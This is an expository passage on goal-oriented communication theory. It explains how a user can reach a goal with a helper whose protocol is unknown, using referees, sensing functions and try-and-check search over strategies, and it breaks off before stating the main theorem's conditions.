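# Goal-oriented communication theory: achieving goals with a helper whose language is unknown

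## The problem of a helper whose language is unknown

Goal-oriented communication theory is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies a party that needs another's help to achieve a goal but does not know what language or protocol the helper uses. The theory asks when the first party can still succeed, and how much time and how many failed attempts this takes. A reliable way to tell whether things are going well is usually enough, although finding a way to communicate can take exponentially long. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan began this work at MIT in 2007, and Oded Goldreich of the Weizmann Institute later joined them to generalise it.

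*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) starts with two everyday examples. In one, a computer has to print an image but has no information about the format the printer accepts. In the other, a laptop could use a nearby supercomputer for a computation that is too heavy for the laptop, but it lacks the language in which the supercomputer takes instructions. Even if every bit arrives as sent, neither task gets done.

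It is easy to see when the printer has produced a page of garbage, but a wrong yes or no from the supercomputer looks exactly like a right one. If the laptop could tell them apart by itself, it would have little need for the supercomputer.

The usual remedy is for a third party who knows both the computer and the printer to write a driver, which the computer's owner installs. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) point out that computers spend more and more of their time downloading languages, that drivers contain mistakes, and that viruses get in during installation. A standard cannot solve the problem permanently either, because protocols, like human languages, are unlikely to stay unchanged. Juba and Sudan therefore asked whether two machines could communicate without the third party. They took the most extreme case they could think of, in which Alice, an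 extraterrestrial, sends a radio message to Bob on Earth. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal had already designed radio messages meant to teach mathematics, physics and even simple stories to any sufficiently humanlike recipient. Juba and Sudan objected that "humanlike" hides strong assumptions about how the recipient will interpret the message.

### What Shannon's theory takes as agreed

The standard mathematical account of communication deliberately excludes this problem. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the task as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, noise disturbs the signal in the channel, and a receiver turns what arrives back into a message. Shannon granted that messages often have a meaning but called that "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The message is selected from a known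 set, and the system must work for every message in that set. The size of the set then gives a measure of information. For example, a teletype with 32 equally likely symbols produces five bits per symbol, regardless of what the symbols mean.

In Shannon's scheme the receiver ordinarily performs the inverse of the transmitter's operation, so whoever built one must have known about the other. *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan's informal 2012 overview, describes this assumption explicitly. The encoder and decoder are designed together, and both ends know the set of messages, the channel and each other. That is reasonable for any system with a central designer. Sudan also thinks it was the right simplification when unreliable channels were the daunting problem. Channels have since become so reliable that the problem it left out, communicating without this shared knowledge, is more noticeable.

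Failures of this neglected kind are easy to find. Sudan (2009), in the slides of *Universal Semantic Communication*, shows a presentation that had worked on an old laptop but came up garbled on a new one, even though all its bits were intact. Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, describes the costlier loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. One team's software passed figures in imperial units to another team's software, which required metric ones, and no error-correcting code would have caught the mismatch.

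### Meaning as what a message achieves

Juba considers it far too hard for the receiver to learn the sender's codebook, which would be the obvious solution in Shannon's model. He appeals to the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, which holds that the evidence never singles out one correct translation manual.

Juba and Sudan illustrate the difficulty with an example in which a third party gives Alice and Bob good dictionaries, except that some symmetric pairs of words are swapped, so that Alice takes "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean counter-clockwise. Alice and Bob can have a conversation that makes perfect sense to each of them, and neither will notice the swap unless they have some way to detect it. If success meant recovering what the other party has in mind, Bob could never establish that he had succeeded. Juba and Sudan therefore count as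 a success anything that Bob cannot distinguish from one. This criterion needs a limit, because Bob also cannot distinguish one silent Alice from another, and nobody would call an exchange with a silent Alice a success. They set the limit by asking, "What does Bob hope to get out of this conversation with Alice?"

The theory starts by defining the meaning of a communication as the goal it achieves. Two parties understand each other, for the purpose at hand, when that goal comes about.

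Sudan gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a city whose language he does not speak. He will never learn most of the language's words, because they will never come up, but he does not need them. He does need to recognise his destination. Without that, he could not tell that something had gone wrong, since any translation of the directions would take him somewhere. If he has "left" and "right" the wrong way round, he ends up in the wrong street, whereas in talk alone the mistake could go unnoticed for ever.

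Goldreich and colleagues trace the idea to philosophers of the 1920s. John Dewey stated it in 1925, and noted in a later revision of his book that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had independently expressed a similar view some years before. Ludwig Wittgenstein then made it famous with his "language games", small scenes in which words serve a definite purpose. In one of them, a builder calls out "brick!" or "slab!" and an assistant brings the object. Understanding "slab!" in that game just means bringing a slab. Goldreich and colleagues see each goal in their theory as corresponding to a language game of this sort. Wittgenstein worked by description and example and did not want a general definition, but they supply one and use it to prove when strangers can play such a game and how long they take to get started.

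One can fairly object that this is a thin notion of meaning, and Juba more or less agrees. Warren Weaver, Shannon's expositor, divided communication into a technical level (whether the symbols arrive), a semantic level (whether they convey the intended meaning) and a level of effectiveness (whether they affect conduct as desired). Juba describes the theory as connecting the first level to the third while bypassing the second, and notes that linguists would call its subject pragmatics. He defends this approach by saying that a precise mapping from symbols to meanings would be useful, but that he knows no grounds for assuming one exists. Weaver (1949) also remarked that communication either affects conduct or has no discernible effect at all. The theorems concern whether the goal is achieved, so a reader who thinks understanding is something more can still accept all of them.

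### The line of work

Juba and Sudan's preliminary paper of February 2007 dealt with a single goal, getting a very powerful helper to answer a hard yes-or-no question. They expanded it that September into a report, *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2007), and presented the conference version (2008) at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Critics pointed out that many goals don't involve computation and that hardly anyone has access to such a powerful helper. A second report, Juba and Sudan's *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2008), considered goals in general, including printing. The general theory appeared first as a report by Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009) and then in the *Journal of the ACM* (2012). It met both criticisms. The helper may even be the weaker computer of the two, as long as it offers something the other party lacks, such as the ability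 to print. Juba's doctoral thesis, *Universal semantic communication* (2010), collected this work and was published as a book (2011). By then the main complaint was slowness, which two papers addressed. Juba and Sudan's *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2011), first circulated as a report in October 2010, studied the case where both sides start with similar expectations. Juba and Vempala's *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* (2011) showed that in simple cases the problem is the same as a well-studied one in machine learning.

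Wireless engineers now mostly use "semantic communication" to mean sending only the data that a task needs, such as a warning that a pedestrian is approaching instead of the whole camera image. In this practice, which Maric (2026) describes in *Semantic Communications*, the receiver interprets the data using a shared model or knowledge base. The receiver must already share much of the sender's background knowledge, as Akram, Rashid and colleagues (2026) note in *Heterogeneity-Aware Belief Synchronization for Semantic Communication in AI-Native 6G Networks*. Alice and Bob's problem is different because they lack this common ground.

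### User, server and world

The general theory calls the party with the goal the *user* and the party whose help it seeks the *server*. (In the early papers, the user is Bob and the server is Alice.) Everything else, including whatever the two act on and observe, is the *world*. In the printing example, the document reaches the user from the world, because some other process produced it. The user sends messages to the printer, and the printed page counts as a message from the printer to the world. In Goldreich and colleagues' other standard example, a user consults a weather server to decide whether to take an umbrella, and the decision is a message from the user to the world.

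The server could be any of many, and the user may change how it communicates as it goes along, so the bits they exchange have no fixed meaning. The world, however, stays fixed, which is why the formal definition of a goal refers only to the world's states.

The theory represents ignorance of the server's language by a class of possible servers, for instance one printer for each conceivable format. The user faces one of them without knowing which, and needs a single way of behaving that works with all of them. No user could succeed if the class contained a printer that never prints, so the theory requires each server to be *helpful*, which means that at least one way of behaving would achieve the goal with it. A universal user is one that can use any printer that some computer can use.

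### Some ideas from computing

A *strategy* is a rule that determines a party's next state and the messages it sends from its current state and the messages it has just received. The user's strategy is in practice a program, which is a finite string of zeros and ones. One can therefore list all programs from shortest to longest, with those of equal length in alphabetical order. Many will be nonsense, but the list will include the one that would operate the unknown printer. A user that tries the programs in order and has some way to recognise failure will eventually find one that works.

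Reaching the right program in the list can take a very long time. There are 2^*k* strings of length *k*, so a program of *k* bits may have almost 2^(*k*+1) entries ahead of it, and each additional bit doubles that number. For a program of 20 bits, the number is about two million. For one of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, it has 302 digits. Goldreich and colleagues say they do not recommend implementing their solutions, which they offer as proofs that such communication is possible.

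Juba and Sudan's original question also requires a measure of each party's computational power. They consider *decision problems*, which are yes-or-no questions about an input of some length *n*. A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of *n*, and theorists treat this as the rough boundary of what is feasible. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2^*n* has 31 digits. Bob works in *randomised* polynomial time, which means that he may also toss coins and may answer wrongly with probability at most 1/3 on any input. He can make the chance of error small by repeating the whole procedure with fresh coins and taking the majority answer. With 101 runs, it falls below one in a thousand.

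Alice is stronger, and the benchmark for her is *PSPACE*, the class of decision problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, however long it takes. Unlike time, memory can be reused. In the board game Hex, for example, two players take turns filling the cells of a board, and the problem is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. A program can do this by playing out every possible continuation, one after another. It stores only the current continuation, which is never longer than the number of empty cells, and then overwrites it with the next. The number of continuations, though, grows at least exponentially with the size of the board.

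Some problems in PSPACE, including Hex on boards of arbitrary size, are *PSPACE-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time program can translate any other problem in PSPACE into an instance of them. An Alice who can solve one of them can therefore in effect solve every problem in PSPACE. Theorists generally believe that many of these problems can't be solved in randomised polynomial time, and Juba and Sudan assume this when they prove that Bob's search must sometimes be slow. If the assumption holds, Bob has much to gain from Alice, and PSPACE is the limit of what he can reliably get from her without knowing her language.

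## Stating the goal without reference to any language

The goal has to be stated in terms of its effect on the world, such as a printed page, which is the same whichever format produced it. The goal can't be to send certain bits, because the bits that pass between user and server have no fixed meaning. It also can't be to put the user in a certain state. As Juba and Sudan point out, the user has to change its behaviour, and with it the meaning of its own states, while it looks for a way to communicate. A goal written in terms of those states would therefore change every time the user tried something new.

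### Three parties taking turns

Time runs in rounds. In each round every party applies its strategy to its own state and to the messages, possibly empty, that the other two sent it in the round before. The user's strategy is a function of the form

(state, message from server, message from world) → (new state, message to server, message to world)

and the strategies of the server and the world have the same form. At any moment the system as a whole consists of three internal states and six messages in transit. Running the three strategies from a given starting point produces an endless sequence of such system states, which Goldreich and colleagues call an *execution*. If the strategies toss coins, there are many possible executions, each with its own likelihood.

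The printing example reduces the job to single bits. In round *r*, the world sends the user a bit *b*ᵣ. The user sends a message to the printer in round *r* + 1, and the printer prints a bit in round *r* + 2. The user wants the printed bit to equal *b*ᵣ.

Nobody knows the probability of what someone will want to print next. Goldreich and colleagues therefore distinguish random events, which have definite probabilities, from *non-deterministic* events, which can turn out in any of several ways with no probabilities assigned. They model non-determinism by defining the world's strategy as a set of probabilistic strategies, only one of which is in force. For the printing goal, where the document is non-deterministic, the set contains one strategy for each infinite sequence of bits the world might supply, and the user has to cope with all of them. Juba and Vempala describe this as an adversary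 that makes all its choices before the first round, so that any later unpredictability is random.

The *referee* is a rule that assigns 1 (success) or 0 (failure) to each infinite sequence of the world's states. The verdict depends on nothing else. If success should depend on something inside the user or the server, such as the user's answer or the server's condition, that party has to report it to the world, where it becomes part of the world's state.

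A *goal* consists of a world strategy and a referee. The world strategy determines what can happen and how the surroundings react to the user and server's actions, and the referee determines which histories count as success. In the printing goal, neither mentions a file format, so the same goal applies to every printer. Goldreich and colleagues propose as a thesis, without trying to prove it, that every goal of communication can be expressed this way. The referee's verdict is always yes or no, so a user that wants sharper pages at lower cost has to decide how sharp and how cheap is good enough before the theory can be applied.

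Some goals in this form cannot be achieved. Suppose the world tosses a coin in every round and sends the result to nobody, and the referee requires the user to name it. The user can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is below one in a million. Forgiving some early mistakes doesn't help, because the chance of being right in every round from some point on is still zero. No server can help either, since it doesn't receive the results. The goal becomes easy if the world sends each result to the server, the server passes it on to the user, and the referee requires only the result from two rounds earlier.

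### Judging an endless history

If a referee judges only complete, endless histories, the set of histories it accepts may be so irregular that it has no probability, and then "succeeds with probability 1" is meaningless. Goldreich and colleagues avoid this by concentrating on *compact* goals, in which the referee's running verdicts determine its final one.

The running verdict is a function *R*′, the *temporal decision function*, which gives each state of the world the value 0, 1 or ⊥. The last of these means "undecided". The referee counts an execution as a success exactly when two conditions hold:

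1. There is some round *T* after which *R*′ never takes the value 0.
2. After every round there is a later one in which *R*′ is not ⊥.

Together they require infinitely many ones and only finitely many zeros, with no limit on how large that finite number is. A run that begins with a million zeros and then alternates between ⊥ and 1 succeeds. A run that begins with a million ones and then stays at ⊥ forever fails. A run with zeros only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also fails, even though the fraction of bad rounds tends to 0.

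The round *T* may differ between executions. Goldreich and colleagues considered a fixed limit but rejected it because they wanted a user to be able to succeed even if it finds a good strategy very late.

A compact goal need not be forgiving, though. The world's state can include a record of all relevant past events, so a designer who will not accept a single spoiled page can record the first one in the world's state and set *R*′ to 0 in every state that contains such a record. Goldreich and colleagues stress that they do not favour any particular standard. A printer's owner can state a goal that requires perfection, allows a few bad pages at the start, or allows an occasional bad page for ever.

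### Many sessions or one

Most of the compact goals in the theory are *multi-session* goals, which are endless series of separate tasks. The world's state includes the current session's number and contents. The running verdict is ⊥ during a session and becomes 0 or 1 when the session ends, so the user achieves the goal if only finitely many sessions fail. The world may, but need not, announce that a new session is starting and whether the last one went well. How a session starts may depend on its number but not on how the previous one ended. The user and the server, by contrast, may remember anything from one session to the next.

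That memory lets the user win the following guessing game. The world picks an integer and keeps it throughout. In each session the user sends a guess, and the world replies that it is right or wrong. A user that works through a list of all the integers, crossing off the wrong ones, will eventually reach the right one and can then repeat it in every later session. If the world's number is the millionth on the list, 999,999 sessions fail and the user still achieves the goal. The user needs the world's replies to know when to stop changing its guess. It also needs the number to stay the same, a property that Goldreich and colleagues call *repetitive*. If the world picked a new integer for every session, crossing off past guesses would not help the user find the next one.

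The bit-by-bit printing goal does not quite fit the definition, because the world supplies a new bit before the printer has dealt with the last one. Goldreich and colleagues suggest either having the world supply a bit only every third round or changing the definition to allow overlapping sessions.

A *one-shot* goal consists of a single task. The running verdict stays at ⊥ until the world reaches a terminating state, after which nothing changes, and the value of that state determines whether the goal was achieved. Juba gives the example of a user that controls a warehouse robot over a network, wants goods moved from one place to another, and should stop when the goods are there. In *Theory of goal-oriented communication in infinite executions*, in his book, Juba (2011) contrasts reaching a certain state of the surroundings, as the warehouse user does, with maintaining effective communication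 over time. He shows that the framework for infinite executions contains the one-shot framework as a special case.

The choice between the two forms depends on whether the user must know that it has succeeded before it stops. With a one-shot goal it must, because there is no later session in which to do better. Someone who wants an unfamiliar supercomputer to answer one question, and will act on the answer, has a one-shot goal. Multi-session goals suit services that run indefinitely, such as an operating system or a network. The user can act on an assumption about the server and correct it later if it turns out to be wrong. As Goldreich and colleagues observe, a user that waited until it could act without risk might wait forever. However, a multi-session goal allows any finite number of failures, so achieving it does not guarantee that a particular session, such as one that makes a large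 bank transfer, will succeed.

Repeating a method that works for a one-shot goal may not achieve the multi-session version. If the method fails once in a thousand runs, it will fail infinitely many times over an endless series, and so it fails the multi-session goal. The user has to make failure less likely as the sessions go on, for instance by keeping the chance of failure in the *i*-th session below *μ*/*i*² for some small number *μ*. The expected number of failures over the whole series is then at most *μ*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 1.64*μ*, so the chance of infinitely many failures is zero.

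### What the server contributes

We can tell what kind of help the user needs by looking at which part of the world the referee's verdict depends on. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish three kinds of goal but say the list is incomplete.

In a *control-oriented* goal, the verdict depends only on what the server does. Printing is the standard example. However powerful the user's computer is, it cannot put ink on paper, so it has to get the printer to do it.

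In an *intellectual* goal, the referee's verdict depends only on the messages between the user and the world. For example, the world might pose yes-or-no questions, with the referee checking the user's answers. A user with enough computing power could achieve such a goal alone, so a server is useful only because it can work out what the user can't.

*Information-gathering* goals also end with the user giving an answer, but the right answer depends on something that only the server can observe, so no amount of computing power would let the user do without the server. Examples are the decision about the umbrella and naming the coin that the world has shown only to the server.

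Juba and Sudan had earlier divided goals more coarsely into intellectual goals, which concern the user's own outputs, and physical goals, which concern its surroundings. Some goals are both. In Alan Turing's test, an examiner converses with a computer and a human and has to identify which is which. This goal is intellectual because the examiner produces only an answer, and physical because whether the answer is right depends on which of the two is the computer.

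### Achieving a goal from any starting point

A user strategy and a server strategy together *achieve* a goal if, for every strategy in the world's set, the execution succeeds with probability 1. This definition assumes that the system starts from one fixed initial state. A user that doesn't know the server's language can't rely on this assumption, because it will have tried several wrong approaches before the right one, and these may have changed the state. For example, a printer may be halfway through printing a garbled page.

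Goldreich and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition. The pair *robustly achieves* the goal if it succeeds with probability 1 from every possible state of the whole system, including every internal state of the server and every combination of messages in transit. If the user and server behave arbitrarily for the first *t* rounds and then switch to the good pair of strategies, they still achieve the goal, because the pair succeeds from whatever state the system has reached. The first *t* rounds can add at most *t* zeros to the running verdict, and finitely many zeros don't affect success on a compact goal.

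One-shot goals need a weaker requirement, since nobody can succeed from a state in which the task has already ended in failure. Goldreich and colleagues call a state *doomed* if the world is bound to terminate in the next step. They require success only from states that are not doomed and where the user's memory starts blank. They also allow a *negligible* chance of failure, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as the task size *n* grows.

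For a given goal and class of user strategies, a server is *helpful* if at least one strategy in the class robustly achieves the goal with it. Juba and Sudan did not require the server to help the particular user at hand, because that would assume the problem was already solved. A printer that jams permanently after one wrong message is not helpful, because no user could succeed from the jammed state.

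Whether a server counts as helpful depends on which class of user strategies the definition allows. If the class contains every computable strategy, however slow, then a server that never replies counts as helpful for any intellectual goal whose questions some program can answer in time, because that program achieves the goal without the server's help. For such goals, "helpful" is a meaningful condition only if the class is restricted to strategies about as fast as the user itself.

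Even if every server in a class is helpful, there may be no single strategy that works with all of them. Goldreich and colleagues show this with two printers, one that prints each bit it receives and one that prints the opposite bit. Each is helpful, since a user that knew which printer it had could send the bits plain or flipped as required. Suppose instead that the user doesn't know which printer it has, gets no feedback from it, and receives only the next bit from the world. The user has the same information in both cases, so given the same coin tosses it sends the same bits to either printer, and exactly one of the two prints the wrong bit in each round. Over an infinite run, at least one printer must make infinitely many errors, so no user strategy achieves the goal with both.

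### How a goal can be misstated

The theory's theorems apply to the goal as written, which may not be the intended one. This mistake is easy to make when setting a deadline. In one of Goldreich and colleagues' examples, the world sends the user a question in round *r*, and the referee requires the answer in the user's message of round *r* + 2. The user can forward the question in round *r* + 1, and the server can reply in round *r* + 2, but the user can't pass that reply on before round *r* + 3. So no server can help, however powerful it is and however well it and the user understand each other. The user achieves this goal only if it can answer the questions by itself. If the deadline were one round later, a server could help.

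A goal may also leave out something the user cares about. If the referee in the warehouse checks only that the goods have arrived, a delivery counts as a complete success even if the robot flattened a shelf on the way. The standard multi-session form makes such omissions easy because each session starts without regard to earlier ones, so in the formal world the shelf may be standing again for the next delivery. Goldreich and colleagues concede that this independence, which they imposed to keep sessions separate, is a somewhat stringent requirement. They also give a variant in which the start of a session may depend on a record of the past, though the designer still has to decide what goes into the record.

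### What the user wishes and what it can observe

Nothing so far requires the user to know the referee's verdict. Juba and Sudan made this gap explicit in 2008 by defining goals in two ways. A *meta-goal* expresses what Bob, the user, wishes for as a condition on the states of his surroundings and the messages he exchanges with them, whether or not he can see all of this. A *syntactic goal* is a test that Bob can compute from his side of the conversation. The test may use everything inside Bob but nothing inside Alice, the server. When it reports success, it must be right except with negligible probability, but it may miss successes.

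Suppose Bob wants Alice to print documents for him. His goal might be for her to enter a state from which she will print any document on request. No number of correctly printed pages would establish that she has, since she might fail on the next. Bob can check a more modest goal, that Alice print the document he has now, by comparing the printout with what he wanted.

Replacing a wish with an observable test can also rule out some of Bob's helpers. If he wants to learn new theorems but accepts only those with proofs, an Alice who knows many true theorems but cannot or will not prove them can no longer help him. Juba and Sudan call a syntactic goal *well-designed* if every Alice who can help with the wish can also help Bob pass the test.

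In the later theory, the referee replaced the wish, and the user's own test became a separate object, the sensing function. The two printers show how such a test helps. Without feedback about the page, the user is bound to fail with one of them. Goldreich and colleagues then change the goal slightly, so that with each new bit the world also reports whether the last one printed correctly. The user can now send bits unchanged until the first report of an error and flip them after that, which works with both printers.

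## Building a test of progress

One user can operate both of Goldreich and colleagues' printers because it can use the world's report on the last printed bit to judge its own behaviour. The theory calls such a judgement, a yes or no computed from what the user has seen, a *sensing function*.

The sensing function outputs 1 for "going well" and 0 for "failing". It depends on the user's own state, where the user can store everything it has sent and received, whereas the referee's running verdict *R*′ depends on the world's state. Each sensing function belongs to one user strategy, because the same observation can mean opposite things under different strategies. For instance, a server's reply of 0 means "no" to a user that assumes plain bits and "yes" to one that assumes flipped bits.

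### Safety and viability

Goldreich and colleagues require two properties of a sensing function, which in their weak form are:

- *Safety*: if the execution fails, the sensing function outputs 0 infinitely many times.
- *Viability*: the sensing function outputs 0 only finitely many times.

Each property concerns a particular pair of user and server strategies and must hold with probability 1, for every strategy in the world's set and from every starting state. If a sensing function has both properties, the pair robustly achieves the goal, because viability means that the zeros eventually stop and safety means that they would not stop if the execution were failing.

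Safety and viability are each easy to achieve alone, but each is useless without the other. A function that always outputs 0 is safe with every server but rejects even perfect pages. One that always outputs 1 is viable with every server, but it also accepts a printer that never prints.

In the two-printer example, the sensing function can copy the world's report on the last printed bit. Suppose the user sends every bit unchanged. If the printer prints bits as received, all the reports are good once any leftover messages have cleared, so the test is viable. If the printer flips bits, every report is bad, so the test is safe there but not viable, and the user knows to change its strategy.

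When a user doesn't know its server, the test for a strategy should be safe with every server in the class, because the user may try that strategy on any of them. The test only has to be viable with servers the strategy is meant for.

Viability doesn't require the test to detect every success. In the warehouse example, Juba points out that the user's sensors may have no line of sight to where the robot puts the goods, so a successful delivery goes undetected. He finds this acceptable as long as the user can do something further to get a positive verdict, such as clearing the obstruction or having another robot confirm the delivery. A strategy may therefore have to produce evidence of success as well as achieve the goal.

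### How soon the verdict comes

Weak safety sets no limit on the delay before the first 0, so a printer could spoil a million pages in the meantime. Strong safety therefore limits the delay to *B*, which may grow with the size of the task.

In the strictest version, whenever *R*′ is 0, the sensing function must output 0 within *B* rounds, with probability at least 2/3. It must also detect stalling, so if *R*′ stays undecided for *B* rounds, it must output 0 within the next *B* rounds, again with probability at least 2/3. Strong viability means that, with probability at least 2/3, the sensing function outputs 1 in every round from round *B* on.

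The condition guarantees at least a two-in-three chance of detecting a failure. It holds from every possible state, so each new failure brings another chance of detection. If ten failures occur more than *B* rounds apart, the test misses all ten with probability at most (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000.

Goldreich and colleagues consider this version needlessly strict, because it requires an alarm even for a failure the system has already recovered from. If the first page is garbled and all later ones are fine, the user does not need to know about the first. They mostly use a version that requires an alarm only when the execution as a whole fails.

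A perfectly accurate test can still let the user make many mistakes if it is slow. Suppose the user receives each of the referee's verdicts from the world, but only after a delay exponential in the size of the task. A test that copies these verdicts never errs, but the user may make exponentially many mistakes while waiting for them. A less accurate test with a small *B* would be better for the user.

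For one-shot goals, the sensing function must be correct when the user ends the conversation. Safety means that a failed task has only a negligible chance of a positive verdict, and viability means that the verdict is positive except with negligible probability. The user's last message often ends the task, so the test in effect has to predict the referee's verdict one round ahead.

### Why a helpful server is not enough

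In the abstract of their paper on compatible beliefs, Juba and Sudan summarise the earlier results as showing that a user able to sense progress can achieve its goal "whenever the server is helpful". The server's helpfulness alone does not guarantee this, since the two printers without feedback are both helpful but no single user can work with both.

If a user strategy works with the plain printer, any sensing function that is viable for it there must eventually settle on 1. Without feedback, the user sees the same things whichever printer it has, so the sensing function also settles on 1 with the flipping printer. If it were safe with both printers, the strategy would have to achieve the goal with both, which is impossible. So no strategy that works with the plain printer has a viable sensing function that would warn the user if it had the flipping printer instead.

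The printers lack a property called *guarded helpfulness*. A server has this property, relative to a class of servers, if some user strategy has a sensing function that is viable with that server and safe with every server in the class. (The formal definition requires strong viability but only weak safety.) The sensing function must be safe across the class because the user may try the strategy on the wrong server.

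Goldreich and colleagues prove that if every server in a class is helpful in this guarded sense, there is a universal user for the class, which finds a working strategy by searching through a list. They also assume that such a list exists and that the user can compute the sensing function and its bound *B* for each strategy on it. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011), a short summary of the theory, covers the most ambitious case, in which one user can achieve the goal with every helpful server. This is possible if sensing is safe and viable with all of them.

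Whether a server is guarded helpful, and therefore whether a stranger could use it, depends on the other servers in the class, which the stranger might have met instead. If the plain printer is the only server in the class, even the "always yes" test guards it, because the plain strategy never fails there. Adding the flipping printer to the class makes the plain printer no longer guarded helpful.

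### Where a test can come from

It is usually obvious that a server could help somebody. Goldreich and colleagues remark that getting from there to guarded helpfulness is harder, because it requires finding a test.

A test is easiest to build when *R*′ is 0 or 1 in every round and the world sends it to the user, because the sensing function can just copy it. This test is safe with every server, and it is viable with any server and strategy that robustly achieve the goal. Every helpful server is then guarded helpful, whatever else is in the class, so the shortened summary is true in this case. The same test works for goals that leave *R*′ undecided for a limited time if the designer has the world count the undecided rounds, accept them up to the limit, and report failure beyond it.

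Much of the theory of artificial agents starts with agents that receive explicit feedback from the environment on the value of their actions, as Marcus Hutter's universal agents do. Goldreich and colleagues instead generally leave the user to judge whether things are going well. They conclude that protocol designers should include some way for the user to sense progress.

The user may also see the world's entire state without receiving an evaluation of it. The user then has to compute *R*′ itself, which adds to its total computation. This is manageable when the goal is printing, but a laptop that needs a supercomputer to answer a hard question doesn't have the power to compute *R*′.

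The user then has to build the test from its conversation with the server. In one of Goldreich and colleagues' examples, the world sends the user a yes-or-no question from a hard decision problem in each session and never reveals whether the user's answer was right. The server answers questions from another problem of equivalent difficulty, so the user has to translate each question before asking it. To test the server's answer, the user runs a *program checker*, a procedure that tests a program's answer to one question by asking the program further questions. Such checkers exist for PSPACE-complete problems, among others.

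The test is viable because a server that solves its problem correctly passes the check from the first session on. It is safe with any server that has no memory, because such a server's reply to one question cannot depend on earlier questions. A server with memory could adjust its later replies to hide an earlier mistake, so the user needs an interactive proof, a conversation in which a weak verifier uses random coin flips to test the claim of a powerful, untrusted prover.

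A sensing function gives the user very little information. Juba and Vempala compare it to the *failure detectors* of distributed computing, which give a provisional list of the processes that have broken down. They credit the comparison to Boaz Patt-Shamir and an anonymous reviewer. A sensing function gives only a provisional verdict on the task as a whole. If a printed page comes out wrong, the user learns that its strategy failed, but not whether the problem was the file format or the page size.

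### When a user cannot do without a test

For a one-shot goal, a universal user for a class of servers exists if and only if there is a sensing function that is safe with the whole class and viable with every server in it. A user that has such a function can work through possible strategies and stop when the verdict is positive. Conversely, Juba and Sudan proved in their second report that every universal user already contains such a test. A universal user has to stop at some point, and it may stop before achieving the goal only with negligible probability, so "the user has stopped" is a safe verdict. It is also viable with every server in the class, since a user that never stopped with one of them would not be universal.

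For a one-shot goal, even a clever learner of the server's language still needs a test. It must decide when it is finished, and any reliable way of deciding this is itself a test.

The theorem also implies that if some user can succeed with all helpful servers, that user's own stopping rule is a test that excludes none of them. This is relevant to the concern that a strict test shuts out useful helpers, such as an Alice who knows many theorems but cannot prove them. For a class as broad as all helpful servers, the test must also be safe with servers outside the class, including malicious ones.

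The argument fails for endless goals because the user never stops. Goldreich and colleagues can still derive a sensing function from any universal user, but it always outputs 1, so the user learns nothing from it. The function is viable for the usual reason. It is weakly safe with every server in the class because safety only restricts executions that fail, and a universal user succeeds with probability 1. Strong safety doesn't seem to follow, since the user may fail for a very long time before it succeeds consistently, and the function outputs 1 throughout. Weak safety is also guaranteed only for servers in the class, so if the same user is paired with a printer that never prints, the function is always wrong.

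In his thesis, Juba describes sensing as "almost always sufficient, usually necessary". He says "usually" because of endless goals. Juba and Vempala are more cautious, writing that feedback is essential for reliable success in a single session but is not known to be essential in any sense for multi-session goals, although better feedback seems to allow better users.

### Succeeding with no feedback at all

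Some endless goals need no feedback because failed attempts within a session don't prevent the session from succeeding. In Goldreich and colleagues' construction, the world starts each session by sending the user a message, which we can take to be a document. The session succeeds if the correct printout reaches the world before the user declares the session over, no matter how many wrong printouts also arrive. The user gets no feedback on whether it succeeded.

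In session *i*, the universal user for this goal runs the first *i* strategies on its list, one after another, giving each the same document. It passes messages back and forth between the strategy and the printer. When a strategy declares the session over, the user withholds that message from the world and starts the next strategy. It declares the session over only after the last strategy finishes.

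Suppose the 40th strategy works with this printer. The first 39 sessions may fail, but every later session includes a run of the 40th strategy and so produces a correct copy. The earlier strategies may leave the printer in a strange state, but this does no harm as long as the 40th works from any starting state.

Some printers may need a few sessions to recover before even the right strategy works. The user allows for this by running each strategy for *i* simulated sessions instead of one, still with the same document. If the printer needs at most *n* sessions to recover, at most 39 or *n* real sessions fail, whichever is larger. The limit *n* has to be the same for every starting state, which helpfulness alone doesn't require.

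The two printers become easy to handle under such a goal. The user sends each bit and then its opposite, and one of the two comes out right whichever printer it has. This also shows how weak the goal is, because the output is the same whether the document contained a 0 or a 1, and someone else has to pick out the correct copy. The effort also grows without limit. In session 1,000, the user runs a million simulated sessions to print one document. So feedback isn't logically necessary for endless goals, but this example gives no reason to do without it.

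### How a bad test shows itself

A user that relies on a test keeps its current strategy while the verdict is good and changes it when the verdict is bad. If the test is unsafe, the user may settle on a strategy that fails. The user can't easily discover this mistake because the verdict stays good, so someone has to examine the output independently.

If the test isn't viable, it rejects the right strategy along with the wrong ones. The user then keeps changing strategy and never settles, which makes this failure easier to notice.

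A user can also abandon a good strategy by applying a sound test too early. For example, a wrong bit from its previous attempt may still be on the way when it switches to the right strategy for the plain printer. The old bit makes the next report bad, and a user that reacted at once would switch back to the wrong strategy. Goldreich and colleagues' universal user therefore ignores bad verdicts for the first *B* rounds of each strategy, so it has to be able to compute *B*. It may drop the right strategy if it underestimates *B*, and it keeps each wrong strategy longer than necessary if it overestimates *B*.

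Waiting doesn't help if false alarms can come at any time. For such tests, Goldreich and colleagues define a looser form of viability that allows at most *B* bad verdicts in total, however late they occur. The user then counts bad verdicts instead of rounds and abandons a strategy only when the count exceeds *B*.

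## Searching for a way to talk to the helper

A user with a list of strategies, each with its own sensing function, can try them one after another and drop each one when its sensing function indicates failure. Goldreich and colleagues call this "try and check". Their main theorem gives conditions under which it works with every server in a class.

### The theorem and the algorithm

The theorem concerns a compact goal and a class of servers, and it has two conditions:

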